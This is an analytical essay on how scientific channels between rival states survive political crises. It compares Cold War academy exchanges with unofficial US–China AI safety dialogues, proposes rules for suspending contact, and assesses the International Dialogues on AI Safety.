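Four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the International Science Council (2022) expressed dismay at "the military offensives" and warned that isolating scientific communities is "detrimental to all". The physicists' union, IUPAP, said it would be inappropriate to bar any scientist, particularly one from a member nation, as long as the work did not contribute to weapons. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which ICSU founded in 1958, also promised equal participation. Its president named Russia as the invader, which the council had not done (Fisk, in *Statement by the President of COSPAR*). All three were applying the principle of free circulation. Like the Antarctic Treaty meetings, they continued with Russia as a member.

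ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies because it doubted whether they could still act independently of their governments (ALLEA, 2022). It acknowledged that the suspension, though aimed only at institutions, might hurt individual scientists.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, temporarily suspended Russia in 2022. Russia then gave notice of its withdrawal, which took effect on 9 December 2025, according to the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. Meanwhile, Norwegian and Russian scientists have continued to assess their countries' shared cod stock in the Barents Sea through a separate group, because both countries need the figures to set catch limits.

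In *The Responsibility of Scientists in a Time of War*, the physiologists Petersen and Verkhratsky (2022), the latter trained in Kyiv, sharply criticised the International Science Council's position. They objected that the council had not even said that Russia invaded Ukraine, and recalled a congress of physiologists in Washington in August 1968, days after Soviet troops entered Prague. The organisers wanted no political statements, but the Nobel laureate John Eccles stood up at the closing ceremony and condemned the invasion while officials tried to stop him.

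The strongest evidence for cutting ties was a letter in which 262 heads of Russian universities declared their support for the war, which weakens the claim that contact with Russian institutions serves peace. Petersen and Verkhratsky argued that influential Russians would press for peace only if they saw their international standing at risk. A committee of Ukraine's national science council went further and wanted to cut off Russian researchers even from published work, arguing that military power depends on science. The Academia Europaea, a society of individual scholars, took a narrower step and suspended only the one member who had signed the rectors' letter.

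The International Science Council has kept to its position. A year into the war, its *One year on* (2023) restated its commitment to collaboration between scientists in all countries and described its work for displaced scholars. In June 2025 its board said that governments should not extend secrecy beyond legitimate need (*International scientific collaboration*, 2025). But keeping Russians as members has not kept collaboration going. Doel finds that international forums have excluded Russian scientists, that co-authors have removed their names from papers, and that Americans willing to work with them are hard to find. Doel suggests this is partly because researchers can now get through global networks much of the data they once needed from Soviet colleagues.

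ALLEA's requirement that members be independent of government would not work for a US–China group, because it would exclude the Chinese Academy of Sciences from the start. It would be fairer to judge an institution by what it does, for example whether it punishes a member for taking part or publicly endorses an attack.

### Unofficial AI talks in the bad years

Relations between the United States and China deteriorated several times between 2022 and 2025. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks. In February 2023 the US secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing over a Chinese balloon, which an American fighter then shot down. In July 2024 Beijing suspended official nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In April 2025 each country imposed tariffs of more than 100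 per cent on the other's goods.

The unofficial talks on AI seem to have continued throughout. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept to their schedule of two rounds a year. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, when most military contacts were still frozen. The International Dialogues on AI Safety did not meet for ten months between Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, a period that included the tariff fight, but the next gap, in a calmer period, was nearly as long at nine months.

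The number of meetings does not show how useful they were. Ryan Hass of Brookings says that progress was "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved quickly. Brookings attributes the survival of its talks to a fear both capitals shared, even when tension was high, that AI could make an unintended conflict more likely. The American academy gave much the same reason for exempting arms control from its suspension in 1980. According to David Edelman, another participant in the Brookings talks, officials in both Beijing and Washington say that the technology is moving faster than government. The organisers also value deniability, since a government that can disown the talks has less need to stop them.

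These explanations are plausible, but the AI talks have not faced the kind of shock that did the most damage in the earlier cases. Sakharov, Belozerov and Lee were all scientists or staff of scientific bodies, so the accusations and punishments directly affected the exchanges. The quarrels of 2022 to 2025 were over Taiwan, a balloon and trade. The AI talks could face a shock like the earlier ones if Chinese police detained a participant, or if an American company traced stolen model weights to someone who had attended a meeting.

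The closest test so far of whether contact can survive a breakdown in relations was the NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026. Chinese scientists attended the International Dialogues' meeting in London three weeks after China's main scientific association announced its boycott of NeurIPS, but NeurIPS had corrected its mistake by then.

### Rules for the next shock

A group that brings together American and Chinese AI scientists should agree in advance on how it will respond when relations break down, including what kind of pause each type of shock calls for.

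| What happens | What stops first | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The governments quarrel over something unrelated to AI | Press events, joint statements and meetings in either country | All technical work, online or in a third country |
| A government detains a member or refuses to let one travel | Public events with institutions responsible for the decision | Private contact, technical work and help for the member |
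| Someone accuses a member of spying or theft | That member's access, and all sharing of unpublished software and data | Work on published material, while a third-country panel reviews the case |
| A government or funder pulls out | That body's seat and payments | Everything else, with a substitute in the empty seat |

An American co-chair, a Chinese co-chair and a chair from another country should decide when to suspend activities. Any one of them could pause public events for 30 days without giving a reason, which would let members satisfy an angry ministry with little disruption. Suspending technical work should require two of the three to agree. When the US National Academy of Sciences suspended seminars with its Soviet counterpart in 1980, its council acted alone and under pressure from its own members. A chair from a third country would face less of that pressure.

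In every case, two named people in each country should answer messages from the other side within two days, and the next working meeting should keep its date. Work on defining an AI incident and on the form for reporting one should also continue, because the two governments are more likely to misread an incident when relations are bad. If a government orders its scientists to stay away, the others should meet on the agreed date and send the absent scientists the notes, as the Western experts did after Sussex.

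The group cannot protect itself from a firm decision in Beijing or Washington to end contact, but it should name a substitute institution in each country now to limit the damage. IIASA's American supporters needed thirteen months to arrange a substitute, and it raised little more than half the dues in its first year. Most possible hosts in China depend on the state, so a substitute there would help in a dispute with one ministry but not against an order from the party leadership.

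Members should prepare for an accusation by logging every file they exchange and every unpublished subject they discuss, with the name of the person at home who cleared each one. The third-country chair should hold a copy. The weapons laboratories had controls in 1999, but Di Capua was explaining them after the Cox committee had already made its case. A log that an outsider can inspect within days would be more persuasive than a later explanation, and would also help the group find a real leak.

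Any suspension should end after six months unless the three chairs renew it and publish their reasons. The American academy set a six-month limit in 1980 but kept extending the suspension for five years, partly because it was waiting for something the Soviet Academy had no power to grant. The condition for resuming should be one that the scientists on the other side can meet. If the Chinese authorities detain a member, for example, the group might ask its Chinese co-chair for a written account of the charges and for help arranging a lawyer's visit. It should keep asking for the member's release, but should not make this a condition for resuming its safety work.

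## Judging how far the Cold War record applies to AI

A channel can survive political crises and still achieve little. The East–West institute near Vienna outlived the loss of its US government funding, yet McDonald found little sign that what its researchers learned reached policymakers. Someone deciding whether to keep funding an AI channel needs to know what it has changed and how far the experience of geophysicists and nuclear physicists applies to AI.

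### Signs that a channel works

Organisers usually report who came and what they signed. Both are weak evidence that a dialogue achieved anything, because eminent people will attend a well-run meeting for the company, and governments gain from looking cooperative. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studies AI policy, warned in September 2026 that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as adding material to a summit document or delaying binding rules. Scientists' statements are even easier to make, since they oblige nobody.

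Even an agreement between governments can be a poor sign of future cooperation. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The two defence ministries also set up a telephone link for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 balloon incident.

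Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. A joint statement is coordination at most. Collaboration normally produces something an outsider can check.

| Sign | Why it is better evidence than a statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants deposit data | Giving up data has a cost | Compare the archive with what each side promised |
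| Someone changes a practice | People who were not at the meeting had to act | Compare dated versions of a company's or agency's procedures |
| Officials receive a briefing | The idea reached someone who can decide | Ask which office, on what date, and what it asked for next |
| Contact continues after a shock | Both sides paid a political price to keep it | Look at attendance and messages in the months after the crisis |

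Each sign can mislead. Soviet geophysicists deposited a great deal of data during the International Geophysical Year but withheld their satellite data, and an official can listen politely to a briefing and forget it. A changed practice is probably the strongest sign, provided the change began after the meeting.

Simply attending meetings may be useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and people who know each other may be likelier to call. This argument works only if the people who attend are the ones who would make or take those calls, so an organiser who relies on it should be able to say how often members contact each other between meetings.

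It would be sensible for each group to write down at the start what signs of progress it expects, and by when. A group on testing methods might promise that within two years laboratories in both countries will have run the same test and exchanged results, and that at least one developer on each side will have changed its procedure because of them. If neither has happened by then, the funder will have learned more than it could from a count of meetings.

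### The channels that historians remember

Pugwash, the Antarctic research committee SCAR and the American academy's arms control committee all still exist, which is partly why people write about them. A dialogue that ended after two meetings has no anniversary volume and may have left no papers. Much of the testimony about the surviving groups comes from people who ran them, such as Joseph Rotblat, Thomas Cochran and Siegfried Hecker. They may be right about what they achieved, but nobody has collected equally full testimony from the organisers of channels that failed.

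Studying only the channels that lasted creates a selection problem, because anything they have in common will look like a cause of success, even if the failures shared it. A channel can also last through luck. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of lasting fifteen years for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as a loyal donor. The chance that at least one lasts is then 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. A historian writing in 2041 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the dialogue lasted because of how it was run.

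Someone could remedy this with little effort by listing all 12 dialogues now, with their members, subjects and stated aims, and checking on each in five years. Cold War historians cannot do the same for the channels of 1957, because no comparable list seems to exist.

The choice of subjects also biases the Cold War record. Scientists met where meeting was possible, so the successes cluster in subjects like Antarctica, where the governments had little to lose. This makes the general claim that scientific contact eases rivalry look stronger than it is.

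### Agreements that might have come anyway

A second difficulty is judging what would have happened without the channel. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Naval officers and diplomats negotiated the rules in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May, and the navies met every year afterward to review incidents. No scientific union did preparatory work for the agreement. It may be the Cold War agreement closest in purpose to the AI incident channel, and it came about because collisions were frequent and both navies were tired of them.

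Governments also have their own reasons to talk about AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, Washington might have wanted a dialogue even if no scientist had proposed one.

The incident channel's resemblance to unofficial American proposals is even weaker evidence, because Chinese scholars were making the same proposals. On 12 May 2026, two days before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, an organiser of Tsinghua's talks with Brookings, called for technical exchanges on safety testing, work on shared terms and a way to communicate about AI incidents. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises Xiao's views and similar ones from several other Chinese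 scholars, some of whom are not known to have taken part in the Tsinghua–Brookings talks.

Comparing cases helps more than finding resemblances between the Cold War and AI. One can compare a government's position before and after scientific contact, or compare two governments when only one had such contact. But even comparing the Antarctic talks of 1948 and 1958 cannot separate the scientists' influence from that of the Soviet bases, because the scientists and the bases arrived together.

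### The theory that experts shape policy

One theory in political science attributes such influence to "epistemic communities". Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a set of problems on which they want governments to act.

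The mechanism begins when officials face a technical problem that they do not understand and whose outcome depends on what other states do. They turn to experts, who interpret the problem and so help define the state's interest. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. If the same community advises several governments, those governments may converge without anyone forcing them to.

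Arms control provides the best-known evidence. Emanuel Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts played a key part in creating the shared idea of nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to go on, and the experts' models shaped what leaders expected. Cross (2013) describes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as the outcome in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

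American strategists held the counterintuitive view that missile defences were dangerous, because a country facing one would build more missiles to overwhelm it, and because in a crisis each side might feel pressure to strike first. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former Pentagon research chief, wrote a paper on this for the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. By the end of 1969 Soviet negotiators were describing missile defences as a possible cause of instability. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites.

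This sequence fits Adler's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Soviet leaders may have changed their minds because the United States had begun to build its own defence system, probably a better one than the unimpressive defences around Moscow. A government can sign a treaty to stop a rival's programme without believing the theory behind the treaty. Scientists had certainly made the argument available to Soviet leaders years before they needed it, but it is harder to say that the scientists caused the change.

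Historians of the IGY and of Antarctica mostly conclude that governments made the decisions. Bulkeley's evidence suggests that ICSU's letters to the Soviet Academy achieved little until Stalin died, and Wang and Zhang found that party and foreign ministry officials overruled the scientists on China's withdrawal. Beck thinks that governments valued Antarctica mostly for keeping rivals out. These historians were not testing Haas's theory, but their archival evidence gives it little support.

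Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states strongly limits how far they follow expert networks. One contributor to the special issue, G. John Ikenberry, found that economists' agreement mattered only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross criticises later research for consisting mostly of single case studies. Even careful studies may have chosen favourable cases. Anthony Zito acknowledged that his case, acid rain policy in the European Union, was an easy test, and he still found that experts had the most chance of influence early in policymaking.

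The two literatures are more compatible than they seem. Experts have the most influence when officials do not yet know what they want, and much less once a ministry has a settled position. The US and Chinese governments plainly have settled positions on chips. They seem much less sure about what counts as a dangerous AI model or a reportable incident, so the theory gives some reason to expect experts to have influence on those questions.

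It is less clear that AI scientists form a community in Haas's sense. They share standards for judging a benchmark, but they disagree about how likely loss of control is and what would cause it. Cross expects cohesive groups to have more influence, and holds that experts lose authority if their goals seem to come from anything other than their knowledge. Company researchers are open to that suspicion whenever they recommend a rule their employer already meets. Adler's community was American rather than transnational. Its members first persuaded their own government, which then argued with Moscow. Many of the AI dialogues have put less effort into persuading their participants' own governments.

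A small poll by Kimmel suggests that scientists would still have much persuading to do. Seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people active in unofficial AI talks each rated 12 possible topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics more than a 50 per cent chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The poll had only 13 respondents, whom Kimmel found mostly through personal contacts, so it cannot support statistical conclusions. But the former officials resemble the people whom scientists would have to convince.

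### Geophysics in 1957 and AI in 2026

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails. It gives people a vocabulary, widens the range of policies they will consider and helps them identify methods that will not transfer. The differences between AI and geophysics show where methods will not transfer, and several change what a scientific body could be expected to do.

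An academy that joined the International Geophysical Year (IGY) could more or less deliver its country's data, but an American academy could promise very little on behalf of the companies that hold the knowledge about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the US and Chinese governments, calls AI the first technology of such importance that no government developed or incubated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models.

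The Soviet Union hid its launch sites for military reasons. AI companies are secretive both because they have military customers and because they compete with each other. Even companies on friendly terms find sharing hard. Anthropic and OpenAI tried out tests of each other's models in 2025, and early in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both are American companies in the same city, and they were discussing products already on sale. An exchange between an American and a Chinese developer would be harder on every count.

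Commercial secrets usually lose their value sooner than military ones. A valuable training method may be common knowledge within a year. A scientific body could therefore ask for results some months after a model's release, when the company has less to lose. The delay would not make details about weapons any safer to share, and it would make the archive less useful for urgent problems.

AI is changing too quickly for multiyear projects like those that scientific unions ran during the Cold War. The IGY took seven years from the Van Allens' dinner to the first observation, but the ionosphere was much the same at the end. The ICSU study of nuclear war took three years from request to report. According to the statement from the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published by Tsinghua AIR, leading AI systems went within two years from well below PhD-level experts to above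 them on open-ended biology questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A three-year study begun in the spring of 2024 would have started with models that were worse than the experts and reported in 2027 on a question that had already changed. The monitoring of Semipalatinsk is therefore a better precedent for AI than the IGY, because American instruments were on Soviet soil nine months after a conversation in Copenhagen.

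For much of the Cold War, scientists could claim to be talking when officials were not. Washington and Beijing now have a dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which refer to the "next exchange", apparently counting the September trade talks as the first. Deciding who should staff the dialogue is harder. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who can test a model have little power and officials with power lack the skills to do so.

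Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks, but Bessent's staff is small and the Treasury has no tradition of working on AI. The National Security Agency has expertise, but including an intelligence service would be awkward. The Commerce Department's testing centre knows the most about frontier models. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, over Burns's past employment, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. China has a similar range of ministries and, Asia Society argues, no body with clear power to judge the risks of a frontier model.

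Scientists could fill this gap, but it is also a reason for caution. In the Antarctic case, each country's experts and officials had worked together for years on the same expeditions. On AI, a scientific group could agree on an excellent test and find that no official in Washington or Beijing is responsible for receiving it.

### Joint research and political tension

American and Soviet scientists met under quotas. Even at the height of their academies' exchange, each side sent the equivalent of only about 14 full-time people, and by most counts only a few per cent of Soviet papers in the 1980s had a foreign co-author. American and Chinese researchers have far more contact. According to the US National Science Foundation, about a quarter of American papers with foreign authors in 2020 had at least one author in China. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that joint US–China AI papers had roughly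 quadrupled since 2010, to about two and a half times the number for the next pair of countries, Britain and China.

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to show how far American investment in China has advanced AI worldwide. No IBM laboratory in the Soviet Union played a similar part in the history of computing.

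Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has kept that place. But a significant majority of American safety papers have no foreign author at all, so the share with a Chinese co-author must be well under half. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it misses both the surge of interest in safety and the worst of the recent quarrels. It also excludes unpublished work inside companies.

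Political tension has since reduced collaboration, and economists have measured some of the effect. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to investigate scientists who had not disclosed their links with foreign institutions, mostly Chinese ones. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with colleagues in China before the investigations with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, to cancel out anything that affected all international research. The China group's output fell relative to the other group's. The fall was larger in fields with more NIH funding and more joint work with China, though the investigators had accused only a small fraction of these scientists.

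Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, applied a similar design to CVs and publications. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Researchers in China cited American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, studied how Chinese researchers were affected by the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in November 2018. They found that those with earlier American partners later published work of lower average quality and turned to partners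 elsewhere.

These studies come closer to answering a counterfactual question than anything in the Cold War record, but they have limits. China's borders stayed closed for longer than most during the pandemic, so lost travel may explain some of the decline after 2019 that Jia and colleagues found. Their sample is in the life sciences, where one public funder has unusual power, whereas much AI research depends on companies. Papers also appear a year or more after the work. Growth in joint AI papers slowed to about 2 per cent between 2020 and 2021, the lowest since 2010, which could reflect politics, the pandemic or both.

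No law forbade most of these collaborations, but scientists gave them up because they were unsure what might get them into trouble. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly warns that AI security should not become an excuse to treat scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as threats, according to AI Safety in China. The Soviet and American academies had to create contact where there was hardly any, but a scientific body for AI would do more good by making existing contact less risky, for example by getting written advice from both governments on which kinds of safety research are permitted.

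### The International Dialogues on AI Safety, judged

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most prominent current channel, and their organisers stated at the start what they should achieve. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, about the first meeting in 2023, lists the aims as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and laying foundations for further cooperation. That month Fynn Heide, who now runs the series, co-published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such events. Its test is how well the events reduce large-scale risks, which is tougher than most organisers would choose for themselves.

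The public record contains no evidence of data sharing, such as a common archive or a joint test. In London in April 2026, the signatories urged governments and industry to exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyberattacks but announced no exchange of their own. Perhaps it is unfair to expect one from a three-day meeting of senior people. Without such sharing, though, the dialogues have so far produced coordination rather than collaboration, as Bucknall and colleagues use those terms.

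The evidence on changed practices is more interesting. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Another developer, 01.AI, joined later. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had met the scientists on the second day in Beijing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing risk that sets "red lines", with "yellow lines" as early warnings. The framework closely resembles the red lines and early-warning thresholds that two of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice ten months earlier.

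None of this proves that the dialogues had an influence. The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments, and most of the companies that made them had nobody at the dialogues. ByteDance, whose head of research also signed in Beijing, did not join them at Seoul. American companies had published thresholds before Venice, and Anthropic's came out in September 2023, a month before the first dialogue, so the Shanghai laboratory had other examples to copy. The dialogues may have helped some Chinese developers adopt a practice that was spreading anyway. It is hard to find even a possible example of influence on the American side. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, which resembles what the London signatories had asked for in April. But the signatories wanted a binding legal compact,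 while the order is voluntary, and officials were also alarmed by the cyber abilities of the newest models.

Few people from the companies that build large models have taken part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 106 signatures on the first four statements. Six are from staff of these companies, not counting advisers and state-backed institutes, and two of those six are from Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta signed.

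The scientists have done better at briefing officials, at least in China, where the organisers say officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers, though IDAIS names only the former Irish president Mary Robinson. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* records that they proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness there, which is the closest their statements come to the incident channel of 2026. The lack of any reported session with American officials is odd, because Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the organiser as an American non-profit. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, asserts in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that unofficial statements such as these informed official negotiations, but it names no negotiation or document, so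 the claim is hard to weigh.

Contact continued through the tariff fight of 2025 and the NeurIPS boycott of 2026. In March 2026, the month of the boycott, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Six people signed all of the first four statements, which is evidence of personal ties, although only one of them, Andrew Yao, works in China.

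The lists of signatories show that people from Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed seven times in 2024. Nobody from either signed in Shanghai in July 2025, after Washington had put both on the Entity List. The Shanghai meeting's different theme and hosts may explain this. But if the listing did keep them away, the channel continued without the organizations that were listed, including a leading Chinese developer, and a count of meetings would not show that loss.

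Attributing any effect to this one channel is harder still because its leaders are active elsewhere. All four founders, for example, sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors included staff of several companies that did not take part in the dialogues. An official who heard an idea from Yoshua Bengio might have heard it through any of his several roles.

On this evidence, the dialogues have met their first aim to some degree and have partly met their second in China. Any claim that they have met the third rests on resemblances. A funder could reasonably keep supporting them, but should not pay more for a sixth statement of the same kind.

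The organisers could collect most of the missing evidence. They could keep a list of briefings by date and office, including what each official asked for afterwards, and release it after a few years. They could ask signatories, before the first meeting and again later, what they believe the main risks are, which would test the claim of shared understanding. Someone independent could compare the safety procedures of Chinese developers whose staff attended with those of developers whose staff did not, before and after each meeting. The result would be rough, because there are perhaps a dozen such companies and the more safety-minded ones probably accepted the invitation first. The same comparison cannot be made for American companies until more of the leading ones send someone.
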